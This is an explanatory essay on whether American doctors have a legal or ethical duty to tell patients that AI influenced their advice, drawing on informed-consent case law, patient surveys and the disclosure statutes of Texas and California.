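A patient who sues for battery can recover nominal damages even if the unauthorised contact did him no harm, as a Pennsylvania court explained in *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996). The court allowed the claim of a patient whose chosen surgeon took over a back operation midway, after another surgeon had begun it. Battery would spare the prostate patient from having to prove injury and causation, but he can't easily claim it, because the surgeon he agreed to would perform the operation he agreed to, and the AI would never touch him.

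To bring the analogy closer to advice, Cohen imagines a patient who consults Dr House, a famous diagnostician, but receives a diagnosis that a junior colleague worked out. The patient might well have an informed consent claim in a state that does not limit such claims to surgery. On this view, an AI system resembles the junior colleague, most strongly when the physician adopts its recommendation automatically. Cohen is unsure how far to trust the example, because it may seem wrong partly because we suspect the junior doctor is less competent, which would be a matter for malpractice law. But he thinks some sense of wrongdoing remains even if the diagnosis met the professional standard of care.

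### Financial and research interests

*Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) is the closest of these cases to a dispute about how a doctor reached her advice. A physician recommended removing a patient's spleen without saying that he intended to derive a cell line from its cells. The California Supreme Court held that a physician must disclose research or economic interests that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect his professional judgement.

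The court did not make the duty depend on proof that the interest had changed the recommendation. A reasonable patient would want to know that it might have, because a doctor with something to gain may be tempted to order a procedure that does the patient little good. Once told, the patient can take the interest into account when judging the advice, or see another doctor.

Other courts have occasionally extended this reasoning to payments that reward doctors for referring patients or limiting their care. A Minnesota appeals court said in 1997 that hiding a kickback scheme "presents a classic informed consent issue". But Cohen thinks these claims never fully developed, and the draft Restatement rejects *Moore* on this point. According to Hall, the draft does not treat silence about a financial conflict as a breach of informed consent, although a note mentions that the patient might sue for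 breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty a doctor owes her patient.

An undisclosed AI system, like an undisclosed financial interest, deprives the patient of a chance to judge what shaped the advice. But Cohen finds the comparison strained, because a financial interest compromises a doctor's reasoning, while AI supplements it or replaces it with reasoning of another kind. Doctors also usually adopt AI for the patient's benefit. The comparison is stronger if a hospital installs a system to save money, particularly if it knows that care will get slightly worse. The patient then has reason to worry, like the patient in *Moore*, that the advice serves somebody else's interests.

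### Answers to a direct question

Courts that do not require doctors to volunteer facts about themselves often still penalise them for lying. In *Howard v. University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey* (2002), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a claim over misrepresented credentials and experience. In *Kelly v. Vinzant* (2008), the Kansas Supreme Court allowed a claim over a surgeon's false statements about his earlier successes. In *Willis v. Bender* (2010), a federal appeals court applying Wyoming law held that false answers about credentials, experience and past lawsuits had undermined the patient's consent. Kansas and Wyoming both use the professional standard, so the duty to answer truthfully does not depend on a state judging disclosure from the patient's point of view.

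The fact is material here partly because the patient has shown that it matters to him. The High Court of Australia's subjective limb similarly covers concerns that the doctor knows about. The falsehood matters too, because the patient relies on it when making his choice. But in *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court disallowed an informed-consent claim even though the patient had asked and the surgeon had misled her. The court suggested that she might sue for fraud.

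The draft Restatement would require doctors in every state to answer a patient's relevant questions truthfully, including questions about the doctor, and to supply other information they know the patient reasonably wants. Hall presents this as a safeguard that reduces the need for a long list of compulsory disclosures. He concedes that it puts a burden on patients to ask, which the UK Supreme Court objected to in *Montgomery*.

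Cohen thinks a patient who asked "did you rely on an AI/ML?" and was falsely told no might have a good claim if they could prove injury and causation. He expects few patients to think of asking until AI is better known.

### Why Cohen finds no general duty

Cohen doubts that there is a duty mainly because doctors already rely on a great deal they never mention. A physician choosing a treatment may draw on a half-remembered lecture, the habits of the doctors who trained her, recent journal articles and the outcomes of her last thirty patients. No court expects her to list all this, and most patients would find it odd if she did. If AI is one more input of this kind, neither disclosure standard requires her to mention it. The professional standard is also harder to apply to new technology, because there may not yet be an established practice for a court to consult.

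Some inputs, however, would alarm any patient. Cohen imagines a physician who chooses a drug by consulting astrology or a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A reasonable patient would certainly want to know. Cohen distinguishes this from using an opaque AI system, even though the physician can't explain why the system produced its answer. Doctors, he points out, have long prescribed drugs such as aspirin without being able to explain how they work. Clinical trials or a regulator's review can give a physician good reason to believe that an AI system works, and there is no good reason to believe that astrology does.

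This suggests requiring physicians to disclose their reliance on AI only when they lack such evidence. Cohen is not convinced that patients would make the same distinction, and asks why lawmakers who want AI systems tested would not simply require testing.

Cohen concludes that American doctors are generally not liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped them form a recommendation. He lists four situations in which a claim is more plausible, though still uncertain: the patient asks, the system is opaque, the system has an outsized role in the decision, or the hospital uses it to cut costs.

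Only the concern about an outsized role depends directly on the amount of influence. Cohen does not say how large a role is outsized, but his comparisons range from a journal article that the physician weighs with everything else to a colleague who makes the diagnosis for her. As the aspirin example shows, the objection to an opaque system is about whether there is evidence that it works, so a well-tested system can dominate a decision without raising that objection. With a cost-cutting tool, the worry is whose interests it serves. *Moore* suggests that the patient would not have to prove that the tool was decisive, though he would have little ground to complain about one that his physician had ignored.

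A direct question may require disclosure even when the AI had no influence. If a patient asks what the AI recommended, a physician who overruled it would mislead him by claiming that it had agreed with her. But if he asks whether she relied on it, she can't answer truthfully without knowing how much it influenced her.

When Cohen considers what the law ought to be, he gives most weight to cases where the physician lacks good reason to trust the AI's output and cases where a hospital policy or an insurer's payment rules keep the physician from disregarding it. A court could examine the second kind of influence fairly easily, because it could read the policy or rules and would not have to reconstruct the physician's thinking.

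Cohen also considers a more demanding standard that Howard Brody proposed in 1989. Brody wanted physicians to disclose the basis of their recommendations, in effect by thinking aloud in language the patient can follow. This would cover AI whenever it was part of the basis, but also the colleagues and journal articles that doctors now leave out, so a court that applied the standard only to AI would have to explain why. If thinking aloud means explaining why the system reached its answer, a physician who relied on an opaque system might never meet the standard.

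### Later arguments and rulings

In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that AI's nonhuman judgement is itself a material fact under *Canterbury* and should not be treated as one more input. In radiology, for example, AI systems guide what the radiologist looks at by sorting the queue of scans, flagging suspected abnormalities and shaping her first impression. Rodriguez notes that courts already care who made a decision when a surgeon is replaced, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Under the proposed rule, doctors would have to acknowledge AI once it becomes a "meaningful participant" in diagnosis or treatment, but would not have to explain how it works or offer care without it.

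Rodriguez accepts that current law does not require this, and the substituted-surgeon cases only partly support it. Perna had asked for a particular surgeon, whereas few patients choose their radiologist. *Hurley* depends on added risk, not on such a choice.

*Race in the Machine* cites unequal care in arguing that obstetricians and other healthcare providers should disclose their reliance on AI that probably encodes racial inequities. Cohen gives the example of a system for breast cancer care whose training data included too few African-American women, so its recommendations are less reliable for them. Doctors might stop using it, but if it is still better than the alternative, he sees some role for disclosure. The AI then matters for much the same reason as Kokemoor's inexperience, because it gives these patients worse odds than the usual figures suggest. Cohen acknowledges that doctors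 often won't know which patients a system serves badly.

Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, again survey American law and describe AI's place in it as uncertain. They suggest shared decision-making as a way forward, in which doctor and patient share what they know and decide together. This may be easier to achieve through professional practice than through lawsuits. Hall reports that the draft Restatement stopped short of a robust version of shared decision-making, partly because courts are poorly placed to judge afterwards what happened between a doctor and patient.

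In 2025, Sara Gerke gave Medical Economics an account of the law close to Cohen's. She sees no general duty to disclose AI use in most cases, with exceptions when a patient asks directly or when the AI's role is material to a surgical or treatment decision. As an ethical matter, she proposes that physicians should explain more as the AI's influence on treatment grows. This proposal does not specify how much influence would require a physician to mention the AI at all.

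No American appellate court appears to have decided whether a doctor must disclose that AI influenced her advice. The existing rulings on clinical AI concern other matters. One of the first, reported in the AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (2026), was about whether patients could have the audio that AI note-taking software records in the exam room. A Washington judge compared the recordings to a doctor's handwritten notes.

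## Whether a reasonable patient would want to know that AI was used

Cohen doubts that doctors have a general duty to disclose AI, mainly because it resembles the lectures, articles and past cases they already draw on without mentioning them. One reply is that the resemblance doesn't matter. Under the reasonable-patient standard, a fact is material because patients would care about it, whatever it looks like to a doctor. The reply has two premises:

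1. A doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find significant in deciding whether to accept a treatment.
2. A reasonable patient would find it significant that the doctor used AI.

If doctors must tell patients whatever a reasonable patient would want to know, and a reasonable patient would want to know that AI was used, then doctors who use AI must say so. Mello's Stanford Health Policy team comes close to making this argument. They give the first premise as the legal rule and cite surveys as evidence that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it. The legal argument works only where courts use the reasonable-patient standard, which about half of American states do not. Some ethicists make a similar argument about doctors' ethical duties, which would apply everywhere.

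The second premise is partly factual, so researchers can test it. But they have tested two different claims: that patients want to be told about AI, and that knowing about it would affect what they choose. The legal test is about the patient's decision, and a patient may want to be told something that has no bearing on that decision.

### What patients want to be told

Mello and her colleagues cite four findings from recent surveys of US adults. Only one is about disclosure. When asked whether they wanted to be told about AI in their care, 63% answered "very true." The other three describe attitudes to AI: 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on it, 70% to 80% had low expectations that it would improve important aspects of their care, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

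The 63% comes from Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They surveyed 2,021 US adults in summer 2023, with a video explaining how AI is used in health care. Respondents rated how true it was that being notified was important to them, from "not at all true" to "very true", and only about 5% chose "not at all true". Women wanted notice slightly more than men, and people over 60 wanted it more than people under 30.

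Few people turn down information in a survey when they have to give up nothing to get it. Platt and her co-authors compare their result with an earlier study that used the same four-point scale. Desire for notification averaged 3.39 for AI, 3.15 for the use of people's health information and 3.13 for the use of biospecimens, such as blood samples. Respondents wanted to hear about all three. Platt and colleagues conclude that health systems should now ask when and how to notify patients, rather than whether to. That conclusion goes well beyond the survey question, which did not mention any treatment decision.

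People also become more selective when they discuss particular uses. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 28 of 42 US patients said it was important or very important to be told about every use of AI in their care. In the focus groups, though, some were content not to be told about AI in appointment scheduling, and wanted disclosure when AI played a critical part in surgery, diagnosis or monitoring. One wanted to know about AI in device monitoring mainly to know whom to contact if something went wrong. That is a good reason to tell patients, but it has little to do with whether they should accept the device.

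Patients in the position of Cohen's hypothetical man disagree about whether they would want to know. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports the views of prostate cancer patients and physicians. One patient compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would not ask about, and said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another preferred to know, so that he would understand that the opinion was the physician's own but influenced by AI. The physicians were divided too.

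An older experiment came closer to the legal test. Park (2024), in *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI*, surveyed 1,000 South Koreans in June 2022. Respondents read scenarios in which a doctor recommended either a needle biopsy for suspected thyroid cancer or open surgery for suspected pancreatic cancer. In some scenarios a radiologist had read the scan, and in others an AI tool had. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 7, how important various facts were to deciding whether to go ahead.

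In the biopsy scenarios, respondents gave an average rating of 5.66 to knowing whether the doctor had used AI and 5.38 to knowing whether she had consulted a radiologist. When a radiologist had read the scan, they gave 5.68 to the procedure's short-term effects on their quality of life, which doctors routinely discuss. Park takes this as support for disclosing AI. But respondents rated everything above 5, including the radiologist's involvement, which Park thinks doctors need not specially mention. It is hard to see why a rating of 5.66 would justify a duty to disclose if 5.38 does not.

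Park also varied how common and how accurate the AI tool was. Some legal scholars had predicted that patients would need less explanation as AI spread and improved, but neither change made a significant difference. Respondents rated most of the ordinary facts about the procedure, such as its benefits and side effects, as more important when AI had read the scan. Park suggests they may have felt more anxious. If so, a doctor who discloses AI may also need to spend longer on the usual risks.

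### What patients choose once they know

Several experiments now suggest that people avoid doctors who use algorithms. The philosopher Hatherley (2024) knew of no such evidence when writing *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, although psychologists had shown that people often avoid relying on algorithms, even accurate ones.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Some advertisements did not mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.32 when it said the doctor used AI for administration, and about 3.15 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis or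 treatment. The differences among the three AI groups were not statistically significant.

The administrative result makes it hard to infer materiality from such experiments. If a fact were material whenever it made people less willing to see a doctor, doctors would have to disclose the software that handles their paperwork. Hardly anyone proposes that, and some of the heart patients said they did not need to be told about AI in scheduling.

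Reis, Choi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in November 2025, reported in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026). They told some of their 1,030 US participants that a practice used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy, and told others that it never did. People who read that the practice used AI were less willing to book, to follow the doctor's treatment plan and to pay, and more likely to want a second opinion. The effects were modest, with the AI statement accounting for roughly 7% of the variation in willingness to book and less of the variation in most other answers. Comparing "uses AI" with "never uses AI" may make AI more prominent than it would be in a real consultation.

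Both experiments are mainly about choosing a doctor from an advertisement, where people have little other information. Informed consent concerns a patient who has already met his doctor and heard her reasons. The questions about following a treatment plan and seeking a second opinion are the most relevant, because the prostate patient would face those choices.

Some evidence suggests that patients react to how much a doctor relies on AI. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, randomly assigned American adults to one of four versions of a description of a doctor. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026) reports that, among the 1,762 participants, trust and intention to seek care were highest when the doctor was explicitly described as not using AI and lowest when she was described as using it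 "extensively". This fits Cohen's suggestion that disclosure matters more when AI has an outsized role.

The same paper describes an older experiment by Longoni and colleagues that recorded whether people signed up for a free stress diagnosis. 40% of participants enrolled when a human clinician would make the diagnosis, and 26% did when a computer would. The information about accuracy was identical. Sign-ups are better evidence of changed choices than ratings are, but the computer in this experiment replaced the clinician, whereas the prostate patient's physician still made the recommendation.

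Other patients say they prefer AI-assisted care. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 62% of 12,652 patients were positive about facilities that use AI to assist in diagnosis. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025) describes a study in which 166 of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by a physician alone or by AI alone. These results make it hard to say that patients in general distrust doctors who use AI, but they don't refute the second premise, because a patient who wants AI involved also has a reason to ask whether his doctor used it, and might go elsewhere if she didn't.

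*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) tested which facts about an AI system affect people's choices. In the study, 3,000 US adults imagined having an AI system diagnose a rash from a photograph and chose between pairs of visits that differed in six ways. Having a clinician present made people about 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. They were about 32 points more likely to choose one if the AI outperformed a specialist than if it did worse than a general practitioner. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic each added 11 points, and certification by the local hospital added 8.

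Every visit in that experiment involved AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred a visit without it. It suggests that a patient who hears only that his doctor used AI is missing the facts he would find most useful, such as how well the system performs and whether a clinician checks it. Park's respondents wanted to know about an AI tool even when it was more accurate than a radiologist, but Bracic and colleagues found that accuracy strongly affected which care people chose. A patient can want to be told about a very accurate tool and still be happy to have it used.

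### The average patient and the well-informed patient

Even a perfect survey would not settle what a reasonable patient would find significant. As Hatherley describes it, Jessica Findley and colleagues argued in 2020 that a fact is likely to be material if disclosing it would lead a substantial number of patients to change their decisions. They expected the use of AI to be material by this standard, because media coverage had given many patients strong feelings about AI. Researchers can measure how many patients would change their decisions, but somebody still has to decide how many count as "substantial".

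Hatherley objects that patients can change their minds for bad reasons. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment on learning that their doctor was gay, and it would be wrong to make the doctor tell them. The example shows that patients' reactions alone can't make a fact material. But unlike a doctor's sexuality, the AI output she relied on may greatly affect whether her advice is sound.

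Another approach is to ask what patients would care about if they understood the technology. In the multinational survey, 80% of self-described AI experts were positive about facilities using AI for diagnosis, compared with 46% of people who said they knew nothing about it. If knowledge makes people more comfortable, surveys of the general public may overstate a reasonable patient's concern. But only 202 respondents called themselves experts, and people who already like AI may be more inclined to learn about it. In the 2026 advertisement experiment, participants under 45 reacted more negatively than older ones to doctors who used AI. Reis, Choi and colleagues suggest that younger people may know more about AI's limits, though they had not planned this analysis in advance and advise caution.

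Park found no significant association between how much people knew about AI and how important they considered information about its use. People who preferred to make medical decisions themselves considered all of this information more important. So a patient who understands AI and approves of it might still want to be told that it was used.

Hatherley thinks a reasonable patient would not be influenced by distrust of an AI tool that is more accurate than their doctor, because it is irrational to be averse to algorithms that perform better than people. In *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* (2024), Pruski reaches a similar conclusion from British law. Pruski reads *Montgomery* as a rule about the risks of treatment, and doubts that merely being averse to AI shows there is any particular risk. If an AI-controlled robot could perform keyhole surgery as safely as a surgeon, Pruski is not sure the two would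 count as different treatment options.

This is persuasive when the patient's only objection is that a machine was involved. But he may have better reasons to object. A system that is more accurate on average may be less accurate for people like him, as Cohen's example of the breast cancer system shows. It may also favour an outcome he doesn't want. Hatherley describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments and prioritised extending life over preserving its quality. A man with prostate cancer who cares more about staying continent than about living slightly longer would have good reason to question such a system's recommendation, however accurate its predictions were. But he most needs to hear that the advice puts survival first, and he would need to hear the same about a surgeon with those priorities who had never used AI.

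The subjective limb of the Australian and British test also leaves some room for patients with unusual concerns. A man who has told his physician that he distrusts AI could try to rely on it, but he would still have to persuade a court that her use of AI was a risk of the treatment, or close enough to one. Pruski thinks honesty may require more than the test does, since a patient who learns only afterwards how his care was really provided may stop trusting the people who provided it.

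### Electrocardiogram readers and UpToDate

Doctors have long used software to guide treatment without telling patients. Automatic readers interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Rule-based classifiers turn facts about a patient into a risk level, and a doctor who is unsure about a treatment can look it up in UpToDate. If doctors don't need to tell patients about these tools, it seems inconsistent to require them to disclose AI.

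People who work with AI in medicine often make this comparison. In *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, a Petrie-Flom Center podcast episode hosted by Cohen, the cancer researcher Ravi Parikh describes an algorithm that predicts whether a cancer patient will die within six months. It is meant to prompt doctors to talk with patients about what they want near the end of life, and in a randomised trial it more than quadrupled the rate of these conversations. Parikh tells doctors to treat the prediction like an X-ray result or a laboratory value, as one piece of information among many. Nicolas Terry, a law professor on the same episode, borrows from Monty Python to ask how many "machines that go ping" a hospital would have to explain. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bioinformatician asks whether surgeons should also need permission for the type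 of suture they use, and whether doctors on call at night should need it to look something up.

These comparisons show that a rule requiring doctors to disclose every piece of software would be absurd. They are a weaker reason for staying silent about AI, because doctors may have kept quiet about the older tools simply out of habit. The *Canterbury* court refused to let medical custom decide what patients should be told, so a court that followed it could not excuse a doctor's silence just because nobody mentions the software that reads electrocardiograms.

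It is also hard to find a feature that separates AI from all older tools. Koliou and colleagues would have doctors disclose a risk estimate for the individual patient or a list of options that AI has ranked, but not necessarily the use of AI to correct grammar in text a clinician has approved. Producing a result for an individual patient does distinguish AI from UpToDate, which describes a condition in general and leaves the doctor to apply the information. But a rule-based risk classifier also produces such a result, and doctors don't usually mention it. Anyone who accepts this distinction may have to accept that doctors should have told patients about some older tools too.

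For Parikh, the need for informed consent depends on what happens after the algorithm produces its output. If a hospital automatically ordered an X-ray for everyone whose score passed a threshold, he thinks the algorithm would be making decisions rather than supporting them, and informed consent might apply. On this view, an old electrocardiogram reader that triggered treatment by itself would deserve more disclosure than a new AI system whose output the doctor weighed against everything else she knew.

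### Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose

Hatherley disputes the claim that a doctor does something wrong if she does not tell a patient that she used a machine-learning system to support her decision. He does not deny that telling patients might be wise. He objects to the argument from materiality, partly by citing Cohen's comparison with other sources of medical knowledge, and considers three other arguments.

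The first argument appeals to risk. Medical AI systems often perform worse in a new hospital than in the one where they were trained, and may be less accurate for some ethnic groups. An attacker could also alter a scan so that a system misreads it, without any doctor noticing the change. Hatherley considers this last danger exaggerated, because such attacks are more likely to be used for insurance fraud than to harm patients, and software can detect most of them. Nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, although it has shut down operating theatres.

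Hatherley takes unreliable and biased systems more seriously, but thinks disclosure is the wrong remedy. A hospital can test a system silently on its own patients before anyone relies on the results, check it for bias and keep monitoring it. If it still isn't reliable, doctors should give it only a narrow role or not use it. He adds that doctors have biases too and aren't expected to announce them.

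Defenders of disclosure had already answered the point about human bias. Maximilian Kiener argued that biased software is more dangerous because doctors can't see how it reaches its results and tend to watch it less closely as they get used to it. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that training, teamwork and the threat of lawsuits restrain biased doctors more than anything restrains biased software. Hatherley replies that experts are also prone to reject algorithmic advice, that the restraints on doctors don't work especially well, and that several of them apply to AI too. Complacency and distrust probably both occur, and a general argument can't show which is more common in a given hospital.

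Another argument is that patients need to know AI is involved in order to use a right to refuse it. Ploug and Holm think patients should have this right because they may have rational concerns about the future, for instance that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. Hatherley answers that people have had similar concerns about managed care, in which insurers control treatment and its costs, yet patients have no right to be treated outside it. As manufacturers build AI into X-ray and MRI machines, hospitals would also have to maintain a second set of equipment for patients who refused.

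That is a good argument against a right to refuse, but a patient can have a claim to be told about something without having a veto over it. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) takes roughly this position on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It argues that patients don't have an unrestricted right to decide which aids a clinician uses to think, but that clinicians should still explain whether a model is involved, what it does and how far a person reviews its work.

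The last argument Hatherley considers concerns autonomy, the patient's ability to direct his own care. A system like Watson for Oncology may bring in values the patient doesn't share, and a doctor relying on an opaque system may be unable to explain why she diagnosed one condition and not another. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who knows which values a system reflects can still discuss the options properly. This depends heavily on the doctor having that knowledge. Hatherley also argues that disclosure wouldn't help the doctor explain an opaque system's diagnosis, since she could only add that the diagnosis came from the AI. But a patient who learns that his doctor can't explain the diagnosis can at least ask another doctor, which he has less reason to do if he believes the reasoning was hers.

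Hatherley's larger worry is that a duty to disclose AI use, though meant to protect patients, could leave them worse off by letting others avoid responsibility. If patients have to accept the risks of AI, developers and hospitals may treat their acceptance as permission to use systems that are not ready, and a doctor may feel that she has met her responsibility by mentioning the software. When something goes wrong, all of them can cite the disclosure in their defense.

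Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London share much of this worry. In their Bioethics Today editorial, they compare a mental health chatbot with an automatic warning that flags patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient can decide whether to talk to the chatbot before booking therapy, so asking for consent gives the patient a real choice. The sepsis warning is part of how the hospital runs, and typically neither patient nor clinician can opt out. Spector-Bagdady and London want evidence to come before consent in both cases.

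The worry is a strong objection to using disclosure in place of testing, but a weaker one to telling patients about a system that has passed its tests. A claim that a doctor withheld information is already separate from a claim that she treated the patient badly, and a court that keeps them separate would have no reason to excuse a faulty system because the patient had been told about it.

### The case for telling patients anyway

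Perhaps the best case for disclosure does not depend on showing that patients would choose differently. Cynthia Chauhan, a patient advocate with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, makes this case on the Petrie-Flom Center podcast. She hopes AI will lead to better treatment for her own conditions, but she considers herself a partner in her care, and partners tell each other how they are reaching a decision. Of an AI stethoscope then in development, she asks, "What is wrong with telling me about that?" If she learned afterwards that her doctors had used AI, she would want to know why they had thought it inappropriate to tell her.

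On this view, leaving a patient out is disrespectful even if the advice was excellent and she would have followed it anyway. Frank Ursin and colleagues, whom Hatherley quotes, go further, saying that failing to disclose "may amount to a form of deceit". That seems right if a doctor only passed on an AI's result but lets the patient believe the diagnosis was the doctor's own. It is harder to accept when AI was one of many things the doctor considered, since few patients suppose that their doctor relies on memory alone.

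Chauhan's argument also explains why doctors may need to do more than answer truthfully when patients ask. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026) surveyed 313 patients of a public hospital system and found that only 43% had heard of AI being used to diagnose disease, although 84% knew of its commercial uses. These figures are rough because the response rate was only 5%. Still, someone who has never heard of diagnostic AI is unlikely to ask about it, and the UK Supreme Court criticised rules that favour patients who already know what to ask.

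Chauhan says nobody could give her too much knowledge, but acknowledges that other patients feel differently. Doctors in the 2026 focus groups worried that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to doctors' paperwork. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports that Mello and her colleagues think it impractical to disclose every tool and warn that trying to could erode patients' trust. They therefore propose a framework for deciding which tools to mention.

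## What doctors' own practice and health statutes require

Patients' stated preferences carry much less weight in the American states that use the professional standard. A patient there who sues because his doctor didn't tell him that AI shaped the advice will normally need another doctor to testify that a reasonable physician would have told him. That testimony may be hard to give, because doctors have only recently begun to decide what to tell patients about AI. Texas and California have passed laws that specify some of what patients must be told.

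### A practice that is still forming

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a bill on clinical AI defines the standard of care for diagnosis and treatment as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful physicians ordinarily use in similar circumstances "at the time in question". Courts that apply the professional standard to disclosure similarly compare a doctor with other physicians. A doctor's duty can therefore change as her colleagues change their habits, and the first doctors to use a new tool help set the standard by which courts will later judge them. If these early users tell patients nothing, a doctor sued five years later for doing the same can point to common practice, whereas she would look careless if they had attached a notice to everything.

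A court could set a disclosure standard for AI before doctors have an established custom, as the Kansas court did in *Natanson* for cobalt radiation when it was still new. But without an established practice to describe, each side's expert can offer little more than an opinion, and the *Canterbury* court distrusted that kind of testimony.

Disclosure practice is taking shape for AI-drafted messages to patients. Many American patients write to their doctors through MyChart, an online portal made by the software company Epic. In spring 2023, UC San Diego Health became one of the first health systems to use a tool that drafts replies, which the doctor can edit and must approve before they are sent. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, members of the health system's AI governance committee debated whether patients needed to know. The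 arguments against disclosure were that providers already used other shortcuts in their documentation and that mentioning AI might worry people. The committee decided in favour of disclosure, and the messages now carry the words "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name.

Officials at several other health systems acknowledged that they did not tell patients about the use of AI, according to a 2024 newspaper report, *That Message From Your Doctor?*, which put the number of users at about 15,000 doctors and assistants in more than 150 health systems. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025), UC San Diego's account of its experience, reports that hundreds of institutions have since adopted the tool without clear guidelines on disclosure, and asks professional organisations to help write national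 ones. At present, an expert witness could cite respectable hospitals that tell patients and others that do not.

At UC San Diego, a committee made this decision once, for all patients who receive such messages. In *Sidaway*, Lord Diplock defended deference to doctors with their professional skill in mind. Neither an automatic notice nor a hospital's decision to omit it calls for that skill. A court that deferred to this kind of custom would largely be deferring to hospital policy.

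Professional bodies have not settled the matter either. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the agencies that license American doctors, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) of AB 3030, the state's law on AI-written messages, quotes the guidance as recommending that doctors "should be required to maintain transparency about the use of AI in healthcare." Taken literally, this would cover scheduling software. The Medical Board of California confirmed in August 2026 that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to give patients any specific notice that they use AI. Neither the recommendation nor the Act gives much help to a doctor deciding whether to mention a risk score.

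### Why it might still be better to let doctors decide

The professional standard has one clear advantage for AI, which is that reasonable doctors could mention a tool that changed the treatment they were going to propose and leave out one that tidied the grammar in a letter. A doctor may use several systems in a day, and she is often the only person who knows which of them affected the treatment. Patients can't tell, and legislators can only approximate the distinction with categories they choose in advance. The professional standard wouldn't require anyone to agree on a legal definition of AI, and what doctors disclose could change as the tools changed.

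Doctors can tell patients how much an AI tool contributed only if they know how much it is affecting them, and some are unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The legislator behind AB 1979, the bill that the Medical Board of California was analysing, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model supported them. They would presumably have ignored the model if they had realised how badly it was misleading them, so doctors in that position could not have told their patients how much it had contributed.

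Another Californian bill, AB 2575, was meant to give clinicians more of this information. Under its April version, as described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), hospitals and practices would have had to give a written notice to staff who use a clinical decision support system (software that informs decisions about care). The notice would have covered the system's intended role, its inputs, its known limits and biases, and how its makers had validated it. For a new system, staff would have received the notice at least 90 days before the system was first used on patients. The California Medical Association opposed the bill, and a coalition of health care and business groups complained that it would "bury clinicians in unworkable disclosure requirements".

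Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, reports that he objected to a different part of the bill, which protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an algorithm. He thought it would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The notice would have gone to clinicians, not patients, but a doctor who has never learned a system's inputs and limits is poorly placed to judge whether her patient should hear about it.

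### Fixed rules in Texas and California

Texas and California replace some of this judgement with rules about particular uses of AI. Texas has two such rules. One is a section on diagnosis in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, which is mainly about electronic health records. The other is a paragraph on health care in HB 149, a general AI law that is now part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). California's rule, in the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), concerns messages to patients. All three were in force in late 2026.

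| | Texas SB 1188 | Texas HB 149 | California AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | September 1, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2025 |
| Trigger | A practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record | A provider uses an AI system "in relation to" a health care service or treatment | A hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health |
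| Who must be told | The practitioner's patients | The patient or the patient's personal representative | The patient who receives the message |
| When | No stated deadline | By the date the service or treatment first takes place | At the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at the start and end of a call |
| Exceptions | None stated | In an emergency, notice may come as soon as reasonably possible | Messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed |
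| Enforcement | Attorney general and professional regulators | Attorney general, with possible further sanctions from licensing agencies | Medical boards and health-facility regulators |

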